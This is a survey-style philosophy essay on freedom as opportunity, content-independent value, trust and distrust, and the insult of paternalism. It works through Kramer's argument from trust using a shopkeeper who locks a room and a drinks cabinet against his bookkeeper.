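# Freedom as opportunity and the argument that restricting people out of distrust wrongs them

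## What the argument says, and the ideas it needs

Political philosophers who object to taking away people's options usually argue that people lose the chance to do things they wanted to do, or the benefits of choosing for themselves. Some also hold that we have a reason to leave a person's options alone because of her standing as an agent, whether or not the options benefit her. One argument for this view is based on trust.

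Suppose Ana keeps the accounts in a small shop. The room behind her desk has a safe in it. The owner has asked the staff to stay out, but the room has never had a lock, and in ten years Ana has not gone in or wanted to. One day she finds a steel door there, and the owner tells her he fitted it so that she cannot take the money. Nothing she planned to do has become harder. Her pay and work are the same, and the owner may fit whatever doors he likes in his own shop. Has she lost anything, and has he wronged her?

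### Freedom as opportunity

Whether Ana has lost anything depends partly on what freedom is. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two concepts of freedom in a 1979 essay, later reprinted as *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985). On an opportunity-concept, being free depends on "what it is open to us to do", whether or not we do it. On an exercise-concept, a person is free only so far as she has "effectively determined" herself and the shape of her life. (Askland quotes both of Taylor's phrases in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*.) Someone too frightened to break with a norm she has absorbed from her surroundings may have many options and still not be free in the exercise sense. Taylor thought that an adequate account of freedom had to include the exercise element.

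The steel door leaves Ana as free as she was under the exercise-concept, because she still directs her own life. But it makes her less free under the opportunity-concept, because she can do one fewer thing, even though she would never have done it. The argument from trust therefore starts from freedom as opportunity.

The line between the two concepts may be less firm than Taylor supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) reports an objection that Eric Nelson made in 2005. Older writers such as T. H. Green and Bernard Bosanquet, who might be expected to hold an exercise-concept, thought of freedom as the absence of every obstacle to realising one's true self, including obstacles inside the mind. But a person will simply act if she has the means and the desire, no contrary desire, and nothing at all in her way. The exercise-concept is then an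 opportunity-concept that counts many more things as obstacles. Even if Nelson is right, this does not affect Ana's case much, because she is blocked by a steel door, which anyone would count as an obstacle.

It does matter who put the obstacle there. If a snowdrift had blocked the room, Ana would have been unable to go in. But most writers who understand freedom as non-interference would deny that she was unfree to go in, because they think only another person can make someone unfree. Here, "restriction" means an act by one agent that makes an option unavailable to another.

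So far we have discussed a specific freedom, the opportunity to do one particular thing. When people say that one person or country is freer than another, they mean overall freedom, the extent of all a person's opportunities together. Ian Carter (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work on measuring freedom, describes overall freedom as some kind of aggregation over specific freedoms. He thinks we care how much of it we have because freedom has a value that does not depend on what it is a freedom to do. Carter calls this non-specific value, though it is more commonly called content-independent value. It follows, he argues, that we should measure overall freedom without weighting options by their worth. If we did weight them, we could value the opportunity to rob one's employer at zero, and Ana's total would not change when the door was installed, whereas on Carter's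 measure it goes down a little.

Not everyone accepts that there is a total amount of freedom worth knowing. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls took "more liberty" to be shorthand for a list of particular liberties that matter for other reasons. Options are also hard to count. A single locked door stops someone from walking in, walking in on a Tuesday, walking in and sitting down, and so on, and it is far from obvious how many options that makes.

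The idea of overall freedom is still useful when the obstacle is a threat. Hillel Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something only if another agent has made it physically impossible. Suppose the owner had put up a notice promising to prosecute thieves. By Steiner's test, Ana would still have the specific freedom to take the money. Carter answers that the notice would reduce her overall freedom if the owner meant it, because it would remove a combination of actions. She could no longer both take the money and do the things that a prison sentence would prevent. A locked door is a better first example than a law because physical prevention is simpler.

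### Moralised and non-moralised definitions

Ana can no longer steal, and some philosophers think this is enough to make her less free. On a non-moralised definition of freedom, any option counts as a freedom, including options to act wrongly. A thief who came to the same door for the safe could have taken the money and now cannot, so the door has made him unfree to take it. Everyone may be glad of that, but whether a restriction is justified is a separate question from whether it reduces freedom.

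On a moralised definition, a person can be free or unfree only to do what is morally permissible. It would be wrong for the thief to take the money, so he was never free to take it, and the door does not deprive him of any freedom. If instead the thief has changed the lock and the owner cannot get at his own savings, the owner is unfree on both definitions. The definitions differ only about options that it would be wrong to take.

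John Locke had something like the moralised definition in mind when he insisted that liberty is not licence. He went further and wrote that a hedge that only keeps us away from bogs and precipices hardly deserves to be called confinement. So for him, barriers against self-harm, like barriers against wrongdoing, need not take away any liberty.

How one defines freedom affects what one can use it to prove. Liedtke's doctoral thesis on Carter and Rawls, *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice* (2025), cites Lars Moen's point that anyone who adopts a moralised definition must already have a moral theory, because they need one to determine which interferences make a person unfree. Carter regards this as a serious defect, because liberals often defend private property on the ground that it is good for freedom, and they cannot do so if they have defined freedom as the absence of violations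 of property rights. Liedtke is less concerned, and argues that theorists can use both kinds of definition if they are clear about what they are using each one for. Ralf Bader argued for a moralised definition in 2018.

Ana had no permission to enter the room or empty the safe. On a moralised definition of freedom, the owner has therefore taken no freedom from her, and any complaint she has must be about something else, perhaps an insult. On a non-moralised definition, she has lost a specific freedom to do something wrong, and we can then ask whether that loss matters.

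### The good, the right and pro tanto reasons

Moral philosophers distinguish two ways in which something can matter. The good concerns how well things go, and the right concerns how people should treat one another. Suppose someone reads a friend's diary, learns nothing important, and puts it back, and the friend never finds out. It is hard to say whose life has gone worse. Most people would still think the friend was wronged, because one should not treat a friend like that.

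On a good-based view, freedom matters because having it is good, for the person or for the world. Someone who holds this view might say that Ana cannot be certain what she will want in ten years, so having more options is a kind of insurance. On a status view, freedom matters because people's standing as agents, who set their own ends and act on them, gives others a reason not to interfere with them. This reason does not depend on Ana's being better off with the option than without it. The two views also call for different conduct. If freedom is good, there is a reason to increase it, and clearing a snowdrift from somebody's door does so as much as removing a padlock. A status view primarily gives whoever has the padlock a reason not to use it.

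Philosophers disagree about how far an account of the right can do without an account of the good. Carter compares Rawls, who thought that a theory of justice needs at least a thin account of what is good for people, with Steiner, who wants to say what justice is without any such claim. A person can hold both views of freedom and think that the owner's door is both bad for Ana and a poor way to treat her.

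The reason not to interfere need not be decisive. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto (Latin for "to that extent") if it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. If Ana has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way finds a man collapsed in the street, she should stay with him. Her promise still has some weight, which is why she owes her friend a message and an apology. In the same way, someone can think both that the owner had a pro tanto reason not to fit the door and that he was right to fit it, given the month's takings in the safe and several break-ins on the street.

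### Trust and distrust

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further element, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. On Richard Holton's account, we rely on something happening when we plan on the supposition that it will, and we can do that while having doubts. Annette Baier pointed out in 1986 that when an alarm clock we rely on fails, we are merely disappointed, whereas a person we trusted can betray us or let us down. She explained that when we trust someone, we count on that person to act out of goodwill towards us, and not just from habit or self-interest.

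Critics replied that we often trust strangers without supposing that they feel any goodwill towards us. Holton looked for what trust adds to reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts, who regards the other as responsible for what she does and is ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley, in work from 2014 onwards, appealed instead to commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a man who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague comes to rely on eating what he leaves. But the man never committed to feeding anyone, so if one day he finishes his sandwiches, the colleague has no grounds for feeling betrayed. On Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment, whatever her motive.

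On any of these accounts, trusting a person means accepting some risk that she will not do what we rely on her to do. We can reduce the risk by watching her or limiting what she can do, but past a certain point, the more we do this, the less we trust her. The owner depended on Ana's honesty every day while the room had no lock, but with the steel door in place he no longer does, at least as far as the safe is concerned.

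It does not follow that he distrusts her. Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, calls trust and distrust "contraries but not contradictories", meaning that nobody can both trust and distrust the same person about the same matter, but they can do neither. Hawley made a similar point about reliance. If I don't ask a colleague for help because I know she is busy, she will not mind, but she would probably be hurt to learn that I distrusted her for no good reason. The owner's reason for the door may likewise have nothing to do with distrust. Perhaps his insurers insisted on it, and he would otherwise have left the room open for another ten years.

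That case poses some difficulty for Hawley's definition of distrust, which is not relying on someone to do something while believing that they have a commitment to do it. The owner with the demanding insurers no longer relies on Ana's honesty, and he certainly believes that she is committed to not robbing him, so the definition implies that he distrusts her. Jason D'Cruz raised a similar objection about a financier who buys insurance against borrowers' defaulting. The financier believes that the borrowers are committed to repaying and does not rely on them to do it, yet it seems wrong to say that he distrusts them. D'Cruz proposes instead that a person who distrusts someone withdraws from relying on them because he sees them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. This definition suits the argument from trust better because it includes the reason for the withdrawal, and the argument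 concerns people who remove an option to prevent its misuse.

D'Cruz's mention of both incompetence and lack of integrity is also helpful, because we can trust someone to do one thing and not another. Suppose that at the staff party the owner also locks the drinks cabinet, thinking that Ana will drink more than is good for her. He is withholding trust in her judgement, because he declines to rely on her to decide sensibly about her own good. With the steel door he withheld trust in her moral commitment, because he declined to rely on her to act rightly towards others when she could do wrong. Many people merit only one of these kinds of trust, such as reckless gamblers who pay every debt and embezzlers who look after their own health and savings with great care.

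Hawley's account fits one of the two better than the other. Ana is plainly committed to not stealing, as everyone is. It is less clear that she has a commitment to anyone to drink in moderation. If she has none, locking the cabinet shows a low opinion of her judgement but is not distrust in Hawley's sense. Hawley counts implicit and even unwelcome commitments, however, so her account may still cover this case. Matthew Kramer's 2017 version of the argument concerns trust in judgement, and later work extends it to moral commitment.

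The argument from trust is as follows. Someone who removes a person's option in order to stop her misusing it treats her as untrustworthy, either about her own good or in her conduct towards others. Her standing as an agent gives others a reason not to treat her that way, so there is a pro tanto reason against the restriction, even if she would never have used the option and is no worse off without it.

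## 1986 to 2003: why an option nobody should take might still be worth having

Ana can no longer steal from her employer, and hardly anyone thinks she should. If freedom matters because it is good to have, a natural reply is that the steel door has taken nothing from her worth keeping. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz defended a view of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Over the next two decades, Thomas Hurka, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer each argued that an option can be worth having even if it is not worth taking.

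### Raz on bad options

Raz valued freedom mainly for the sake of autonomy, and he thought of an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. As Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously*, she must be capable of making her own choices, have an adequate range of significant options, and be independent, meaning that nobody coerces or manipulates her. The range matters because people can lose control of their lives even when nobody interferes. Raz's example is a man who has fallen into a pit and has only trivial choices left.

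People can have all of this and use it badly, so Raz distinguished the capacity for autonomy from success in using it. He wrote that "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good." He concluded that a state can remove some bad options, or discourage people from taking them, without making anyone's autonomy less valuable, as long as it does not infringe basic liberties.

This view explains some judgements that are awkward for anyone who values freedom as such. Raz can explain why freedom of religion matters more than the freedom to be cruel to animals, since a religious life can be good and cruelty cannot. If a school-leaver can already train as a nurse, a carpenter or a teacher, it is hard to see what she would gain from also being able to become a burglar.

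But Raz claimed both that autonomy has no value when people misuse it and that bad options add nothing, and it is possible to accept one claim without the other. Suppose a bookkeeper stays honest for ten years with an open safe behind her. She is using her autonomy in pursuit of the good, as Raz requires. If her honesty is her own choice partly because the safe was open, then the bad option of stealing has contributed to something Raz values. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that both claims are too strong. Wall also disagrees with Raz, arguing in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may not have an adequate range of options unless it includes some that are in some respects immoral.

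### Hurka on refusing

In 1987 the Canadian moral philosopher Hurka suggested what an open safe adds to the life of someone who leaves it alone. On his view, when we choose, we make a difference to the world both by what we take and by what we turn down. But turning down an option makes a difference only if we could have taken it.

Suppose Beth delivers the post in a small town. She could have had any of ten jobs there, and one of the nine she turned down was collecting debts for a loan shark by threatening the debtors. Carla also delivers the post, but no other job was open to her. Ten facts depend on Beth's decision, because she chose to deliver the post and chose not to do any of the nine other jobs. Carla does not collect debts either, but this is not her doing, because she would not have been collecting them even if she had wanted to.

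If the police arrest the loan shark before Beth starts looking for work, she still delivers the post and still has eight other jobs to turn down. But whether she works for the loan shark no longer depends on her. On Hurka's argument, this is what someone loses when she loses an option she would never have taken, even if it never tempted her.

Strictly, Carla has more than one option, because she could stay in bed. Kramer has argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can take away our ability to refrain from an action. A captor can push a prisoner through a doorway and even move his legs for him, but the prisoner has not walked through it unless he meant to. If we count doing nothing as an option, Beth has eleven and Carla has two, so Beth still has nine more.

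Wall describes a case that supports Hurka. Someone weighs several options and picks the one she thinks best, then discovers it was the only one she had. She deliberated just as carefully and did what she would have done anyway, but on learning the truth she would judge that her choice had lacked something. Wall infers that autonomy depends partly on what we could have done if we had decided differently.

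It is less clear that Ana refused anything. She never thought about the safe, so it may seem odd to say she decided not to empty it. Kramer would say that refusals can be implicit, and we do sometimes speak this way. We call a husband faithful even if he has never considered an affair. But if every unconsidered option counts, Ana has also refused to paint the shop purple, with a separate refusal for each day of the week. Hurka's argument shows at most that each option adds something, and many must add very little.

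### Two arguments for content-independent value

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter argued at length that freedoms have content-independent value, in addition to any value they have because of what they allow us to do.

One of Carter's arguments begins from our ignorance of the future. We want to be able to satisfy our future desires as well as our present ones, but we cannot be sure what they will be. We therefore have a reason to want more options, whatever they are. Liedtke gives the example of a man who lives near a techno club but has no interest in techno. He may develop a taste for it later, and then he will need the club. Carter also drew on a social version of the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that civilisation advances largely through accidents nobody could have planned, so a society needs to leave plenty of room for them.

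Liedtke doubts that this reasoning covers every option. The freedom to swallow poison seems unlikely to become good for anyone, unless whatever a person comes to want is thereby good for her. Bader suggested another difficulty to him. We can explain the value of the techno club without valuing freedom as such, by considering how good it would be for the man to go there if he came to like techno, and how likely he is to come to like it. Carter would answer that we are never entitled to rule out an option as meaningless. But even if he is right, we can often tell that one option is a much better bet than another.

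The argument from uncertainty also gives the wrong sort of reason in Ana's case. It implies that the unlocked room was valuable to her because she might one day want to steal from her employer. It may have been, if she was going to fall into debt, but she could hardly complain to the owner on that ground.

Carter's other argument is that freedom is part of autonomy and agency, which are good, and not only a means to them. This argument does not depend on anyone changing her mind. To be an agent is to make choices and be responsible for them, and Carter thinks we are agents to a greater degree the more often we are able to say no. Even someone who has poison in the house and leaves it alone has declined to take it, and her ability to decline is part of her agency.

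In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer made a similar argument and called this value content-independent. He thinks we exercise autonomy by abstaining from things as well as by doing them, and a person with very narrow options lacks the room to do either properly. Being free to commit suicide therefore generally adds to someone's autonomy, even though using that freedom would end their autonomy.

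Kramer separates the value of doing something from the value of being free to do it. In 2008 he and Carter divided the second value into the value a freedom has because of its content and the value it has as a freedom. These three values can differ in Ana's case. It would be bad for her to steal. It may also be bad for her to be able to steal, because if money went missing she would be the first suspect. Yet on Kramer's view, being able to steal adds something to her autonomy. He can therefore say both that the steel door deprived her of something and that she is better off with the door there.

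### Later tests of these claims

Intropi (2021), in *Moralised Definitions of Freedom, Autonomy, and the Personal Value of Opportunities*, asks whether options that it would be wrong to take have personal value, that is, whether they contribute to the autonomy or wellbeing of the people who have them. He argues that the familiar criticisms of moralised definitions of freedom depend on these options having such value. If the option to steal is good for Ana in some way, then a definition that doesn't count it as a freedom leaves out something that matters to her.

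Intropi also discusses whether Kramer's argument can serve as an internal critique of Raz, relying only on what Raz already accepts. The example of the honest bookkeeper suggests how it might. But Raz could reply that people can exercise their autonomy by refusing good options. Beth turned down eight decent jobs as well as the loan shark's, so it is fair to ask what the loan shark's offer added to her autonomy.

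A defender of bad options could say that nine refusals are worth more than eight simply because there are more of them. This makes an option's value independent of its content, but it also means the chance to work for a loan shark was worth no more than the chance to work in a second, identical bakery. Or she could say that the ninth refusal was special because only there did Beth show that she would not do wrong for money. That seems closer to what people admire in someone who stays honest beside an open safe. But then the option is valuable because it is bad, so its value depends on its content. Bader put this problem to Liedtke, who accepts it. The argument from refusal may explain why bad options can enhance autonomy, but it does not show that more options are better whatever they are.

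Intropi's later work on wellbeing starts from a 2005 argument by Serena Olsaretti. Olsaretti assumed a hybrid account of wellbeing, on which something improves a person's life only if it is objectively good and the person endorses it. She argued that people are less likely to endorse what they are forced to do. Exercise is good for a flight attendant, for example, but if her airline will ground her for gaining weight, she may exercise only to keep her job and take no satisfaction in it.

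Intropi extends this from threats to the outright removal of options. If a family locks its members in a room together every Christmas, someone who would happily have stayed may come to hate the occasion. So the freedom to leave can matter even to a person who would be better off not using it. One might object that she only needs to believe she is free to leave. He answers that people usually know what they are free to do, and that a liberal state should not deceive them about it.

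However, the connection between removing options and losing endorsement is empirical and has exceptions. Most people would still be glad to be alive even if they had no means of killing themselves. Intropi accepts that the argument therefore does not show that every freedom has value. He proposes instead that other people have more reason to believe someone endorses what she does if she could have done something else. A state that wants to know whether its citizens are living well, and does not want to question them about their feelings, can learn more by leaving the alternatives open and seeing what they choose.

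This is a more promising route to content-independent value, though the value is now to the observer. It fits the shop rather well, since the owner learned something about Ana's honesty by leaving the room unlocked for ten years and will learn nothing more about it by keeping the room behind a steel door.

### Does the value belong to freedom itself?

Bader raises a more general objection in a footnote to *Liberty and justice*. He grants that being free to do something can be valuable in a particular context even if doing it would not be, for instance because having the option makes the person more autonomous. But in other contexts, additional options make people less autonomous by weakening their control over their lives and making it harder to deliberate. Because this value depends on the context, Bader argues, it does not belong to the freedom as such. The only value the freedom has as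 such comes from the value of using it.

Wall describes what he calls enticing options, which attract a person so strongly that she can predict they will lead her away from the life she wants. His extreme example is the Sirens' song, which no sailor who hears it can resist. Closing off options also doesn't always make people less autonomous. People who marry give up some of their future options, and may be living on their own terms in doing so.

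Carter has a partial answer, since he never claimed that freedom is unconditionally valuable. Whether its value depends on context is also a separate question from whether it depends on content. An umbrella is useful only in the rain, for example, but its color makes no difference to its usefulness. The steel door did not spare Ana an excess of options or a temptation, so Bader's objection does not show that she lost nothing. It does show that we cannot infer a loss merely because she no longer has a freedom she once had.

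*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino 2014) rejects content-independent value altogether. It begins with a comparison much like Hurka's. Vasilij and Rose are equally contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where he could not be anything else, and Rose lives in New York, where she has ten ways of living open to her. Pellegrino agrees that Rose seems to have the better life, and that this looks like evidence that freedom is valuable in itself.

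But then Pellegrino compares three other people. Ludwig is a fine pianist whose family started him on the piano at five, and who never had a chance to consider anything else. Franz, a peasants' son, took up the violin late and by choice. Wolfgang has drifted freely from one failed enterprise to another and achieved nothing. Most of us would rank Franz's life first and Wolfgang's last. Pellegrino thinks that someone who values freedom as such must rank Wolfgang above Ludwig and level with Franz.

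He makes the same point about sets of options. Suppose one option is valuable and the others are idle, meaning neither good nor bad. He argues that if we value freedom as such, we must prefer four idle options to a pair that includes the valuable one. For any set that contains something worth doing, we must prefer some larger set of idle options. He calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion.

Some of this does not follow, because Carter thinks that options also have value because of their content, which can be added to their value as freedoms. Suppose each option counts for one point as a freedom, and the valuable option counts for five more because of its content. The pair then scores seven, more than the four idle options, which score four. Similarly, Ludwig's music can make up for his lack of choice.

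The repugnant conclusion is harder to escape, because eight idle options would score eight. Carter could avoid it by saying that each new option adds less than the one before. If the first adds one point, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, any number of idle options would total less than two points, well below the pair's six and a half. But he would then have to deny that the value of freedom rises in proportion to its amount. Kramer is already cautious about this, since he says that more freedom puts us in a better position to succeed in our projects at least up to some very high level.

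Pellegrino himself proposes that freedom has no value but enables other things to have it. He compares it to the silly jokes friends tell one another, which are worth nothing in themselves but bring out what is good in the friendship. In the same way, Rose's commitment to communism is worth more because she could have chosen otherwise, while Wolfgang's failures are worse because he chose them freely.

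This disagreement matters less than it might seem in a case like Ana's. Pellegrino ranks a valuable option with nine idle ones above the same option alone, so he too could hold that Ana's honest work was worth more when the room was unlocked. He would say, though, that the added value lay in the work, not in the freedom.

### Losing something and being wronged

If the steel door has made Ana slightly less autonomous, a fallen beam across the same doorway would have done so too. Wall concludes that interference by other people matters less to the value of our options than philosophers usually claim.

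The owner could also make up the loss by giving Ana keys to the stockroom and the roof terrace on the day he fits the door, so that she ends up with more options than before. If her only complaint was that she had lost something good, this ought to settle it. But she might reasonably still resent the door, since he fitted it to stop her from stealing.

Bader points out that if liberty is something to respect and not only a good to promote, making a person unfree to do something can be wrong however little it mattered to her. In a well-known example of such respect, most people think that a doctor must accept a competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment, even when the treatment would clearly be best for her. Wall, who is interested only in wellbeing, deliberately sets this example aside.

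Taking something good from a person often wrongs her, but not always. If a widow runs a flower shop, a burglar who takes her vase wrongs her, but a rival florist who takes half her customers may cost her far more without wronging her, because she had a right to the vase and none to the customers. Ana had no right to enter the owner's back room. To show that he wronged her, one must show both that being able to go in was good for her and that she had a claim against him not to shut her out for the reason he did. Intropi took a step in this direction in 2022, when he recast Hurka's argument as a reason against interfering with people.

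## 2000 to 2017: the insult in paternalism and Kramer's argument from trust

A shop owner locked the drinks cabinet at the staff party because he thought Ana would drink more than was good for her. Restricting someone for her own good is paternalism. Ana might resent it even if she had planned to drink only orange juice, and even though the drinks were his to lock up. Since 2000 several philosophers have traced this kind of resentment to the low opinion of a person that motivates the restriction. Kramer's argument from trust is similar, but he draws a stronger conclusion than most.

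### Where the insult lies

In 2000, Seana Shiffrin, who works on moral philosophy and law, published an influential account of a doctrine that allows courts to refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call the doctrine paternalist because it seems to protect people from their own bad bargains. Shiffrin thought that whether it is paternalist depends on the court's motive. A judge may refuse to enforce a contract because she does not want the court to help one person exploit another, and she can do so without thinking the victim incapable of looking after himself.

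On Shiffrin's definition, someone acts paternalistically when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks her own is better. She can do this without violating his rights. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, gives the example of Angus, who is trying to stop smoking, and his brother Malcolm, who doubts that he will succeed. Every morning Malcolm buys all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm has treated Angus like a child, even though Angus had no right to find cigarettes on the shelves and may have more opportunities in the long run if he stops smoking.

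Shiffrin's paternalist also doesn't have to be trying to help. Suppose a philosopher in the audience at a conference is asking an important question badly, and another interrupts and asks it for him because she wants to hear the answer. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism because the question was his to ask and she took it over, thinking she could ask it better.

Jonathan Quong found this too broad. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) he counts an act as paternalistic only if the agent is trying to improve another person's life or advance his interests, and is acting on a negative judgement about his ability to do this for himself, even if he had the relevant information. Quong thinks this judgement is what makes paternalism wrong. Someone who acts on it treats an adult as if he lacked, at least for the moment, the ability to pursue his own good rationally. Following Rawls, Quong thinks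 this ability is part of what gives people their moral status, so he holds that the paternalist treats the other person as an inferior.

Fox objects that a judgement alone cannot move anyone to act. A sailor who believes the Earth is round will not set off westwards unless he also wants to get somewhere. Similarly, the owner could think Ana hopeless with drink and do nothing about it. To explain the lock, we have to know whether he wanted to spare her a bad night or himself embarrassment in front of his customers. Fox would call him a paternalist only in the first case.

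Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), agrees with Shiffrin that paternalists insult people, but he thinks the insult lies in what their actions express, whatever their motives. On his view, a paternalistic act expresses that the actor knows better than another person about something that is normally that person's to decide. He points out that people often insult others without meaning to, and he thinks they can be paternalistic unintentionally too. His example is a park ranger who puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks to protect a delicate lichen. She has not thought about the climbers, but there have been accidents on those rocks, and the climbers may reasonably take the sign to mean that she does not think they can look after themselves.

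Cornell has a more general reason for setting motives aside, which he takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Alfred wants his sick wife dead and gives her what he believes is poison, but the drug is actually the only cure for her illness. Alfred is a bad man, but it was surely permissible to give her the drug. If motives bear on our judgment of the agent and not on whether the act was permissible, and if paternalism counts against an act, then paternalism cannot consist in a motive. Cornell adds that a law usually has many authors who support it for different reasons, so it is hard to identify a single motive behind it.

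Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, argues that Cornell's account has strange results. Cornell accepts that what an act expresses depends on which explanations are available to the people affected. Turner imagines a government with a long record of leaving people alone. Its ministers come to believe that citizens cannot run their own lives and begin restricting them for their own good, giving plausible cover stories about public health. As long as nobody suspects the real motive, the policies do not express the insulting idea, so on Cornell's account they are not paternalistic. Turner also points out that a government could remove the wrong through a public relations campaign, if it persuaded citizens over several decades to see its restrictions as signs of concern instead of contempt.

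These objections seem right about the secret case. The shop owner would still have been at fault if he had told Ana that he had lost the key to the cabinet. But the climbers have some complaint too, if only that the ranger could have added a few words about lichen to her sign. Bad motives and careless messages may give people two different grounds for complaint. The argument from trust relies mainly on the first, because it is about people who remove an option *in order to* stop someone misusing it.

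### Kramer's argument

Kramer sets out his version in *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), arguing against governments that remove harmful options to make their citizens' lives better. His main example is the freedom to disembowel oneself. Doing so would be terrible for almost anyone, but Kramer says that the freedom to do it "is far from valueless" and that keeping it is "typically a hallmark of respect for one's deliberative maturity". We leave adults alone with kitchen knives partly because we credit them with enough sense not to turn the knives on themselves. A state that removed the option so that nobody could use it would show that it did not trust people to make a suitable decision.

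Kramer says the same about recreational drugs. When a state bans a hallucinogen to protect the people who would take it, it treats a citizen "as if she cannot be trusted to look after her own good".

His argument can be set out like this:

1. To leave an adult of sound mind free to harm herself is to credit her with enough judgement to decide sensibly whether to do it.
2. To remove the option so that she cannot use it is to treat her as unable to look after her own good.
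3. The state may not treat an adult of sound mind in this way.
4. So the state may not remove an option from an adult of sound mind in order to stop her harming herself with it.

The trust here is trust in a citizen's judgement. A state can rely on that judgement whatever the option is, so Kramer thinks the argument helps to show that freedom has content-independent value.

The first premise is not needed, because the conclusion follows from the other two. It is also only generally true, as Kramer acknowledges with the word "typically". States leave people free to do many things, probably including disembowelment, because no official has ever thought about them. But the premise explains why a freedom might matter to someone who would never use it, since she may value what it shows about how other people regard her.

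The second premise depends on the state's purpose. Suppose a government bans a drug because the trade in it pays for a civil war abroad. The government expresses no opinion about users' judgement, even though they lose the same option as under a ban meant to protect them. In *The Quality of Freedom*, Kramer held that whether someone is unfree does not depend on the intentions of whoever blocks the option. So on his view users are equally unfree under both bans, but only the protective ban shows a lack of trust in them. In 2022, Intropi asked whether people have any complaint about restrictions that are not motivated by distrust.

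A minister who bans the drug so that a citizen will not take it has acted to prevent her from deciding, because he thinks she might decide badly. This goes beyond a lack of trust, which would only mean not relying on her, and it is fair to call it treating her as untrustworthy.

The third premise is the most contestable. Kramer defends it by appealing to the respect that a state owes its citizens as agents, not to the bad effects of distrust on their lives. He says more about the wrong attitude for a state to take in his sixth chapter, where he argues against a form of perfectionism, the view that the state should encourage good ways of living and discourage bad ones. He compares a state that tries to improve its citizens' characters to a village busybody, or "quidnunc", who hands out boxes of homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to behave better. Her fault is that she meddles in what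 is none of her business. She takes nothing away from anyone, so this objection covers more than restrictions.

Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, replies that the comparison begs the question. Some perfectionists, including Raz, Wall and Tahzib, believe the state has a duty to help citizens lead good lives. If it does, the state is no more a busybody than a teacher who corrects her pupils' spelling, because citizens' lives are its business.

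Tahzib's reply answers the charge of meddling but leaves open whether the third premise is true. A state might have a duty to look after people and still not be permitted to override their choices, like a doctor whose competent patient refuses treatment. It could fund concert halls and warn people about hallucinogens, but not take the drugs away.

### Always wrong?

Kramer holds that restrictions of this kind are always wrong, a much stronger claim than that there is a pro tanto reason against them. Suppose that banning some drug would save a thousand people a year, all of sound mind and well aware of the risk. On Kramer's view, the state would wrong the people it saved, whereas someone who accepts only a pro tanto reason can say that the lives outweigh the insult and that the state has at most an awkward duty to explain itself.

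The considerations about trust do not seem strong enough to establish this by themselves. Someone could agree that the ban was insulting but think the insult matters much less than saving a thousand lives. Many people take roughly this attitude to seat belt laws, which they find a little patronising but would not repeal. A defender of Kramer would have to show that we may not trade respect for people's judgement against their safety, which is the point in dispute.

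Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that writers on paternalism often start from opposition to it and present arguments for even a limited form of it as controversial. Richard Arneson is an exception. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he examined earlier arguments against hard paternalism, which means restricting people for their own good even when their choices are fully voluntary. He concluded that the arguments of principle against it fail, and that even someone who believes in a right to self-determination should reject them. He also thinks paternalism can be morally acceptable and sometimes required, though he does not try to prove this in the essay.

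### Do the exceptions leave a workable line?

Kramer thinks the state may intervene when people act self-destructively because they are mentally ill, drunk, hallucinating or addicted, and when they are in danger because they have seriously mistaken the facts of their situation. If a hiker is about to drink from a stream that she does not know is poisoned, a ranger who pulls her back casts no doubt on her judgement. Quong's definition has much the same effect, because it depends on what we think of a person's abilities, assuming that she is informed.

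Kramer does not say exactly how far the exceptions extend. That need not be a serious fault, since doctors regularly decide whether patients are competent to refuse treatment without a sharp line to guide them. But some cases are difficult for reasons that have little to do with vagueness.

In Kramer's main example, someone picks up a knife and announces that she is going to disembowel herself. Most of us would conclude that she was ill, and on that ground Kramer would let the state stop her. If we always drew this conclusion, the freedom to disembowel oneself would belong only to people who were never going to use it. Kramer could accept that, because he argues that the freedom matters as a mark of other people's confidence. He could say that a state may restrain the woman with the knife but may not take everyone's knives away in advance. But if the choice itself is the only evidence of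 illness, a state could use the same reasoning about any choice it thought foolish enough, such as taking hallucinogens.

Milder troubles raise the same problem. Fox thinks that if a friend is feeling particularly low, it is right simply to lock away his brandy and firearms, and that there would be nothing to apologise for afterwards. But someone can be very low without being mentally ill, and if this man is sober and knows the facts, he does not clearly fall under any of Kramer's exceptions. Kramer's conclusion concerns the state, so he need not condemn the person who locks the things away. He would still have to say either that a police officer may not do the same or that low spirits of this kind already count as unsoundness of mind.

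In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) distinguishes cases in which a person's present judgement about what to do is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook from cases in which it is mistaken only by an external standard. Suppose a piano tuner cares about his hearing more than almost anything, yet stands beside the loudspeakers at a concert every Saturday without earplugs. He is neither ill nor drunk, and he has read the leaflets about hearing damage. Perhaps he never quite connects what he has read with what he is doing. Kramer allows for mistakes about the facts, but this man seems to know the facts and fail to apply them. If the state capped the volume for his sake, it would be enforcing his own priorities, which seems less insulting than imposing somebody else's, though it would still be doubting his ability to act on them.

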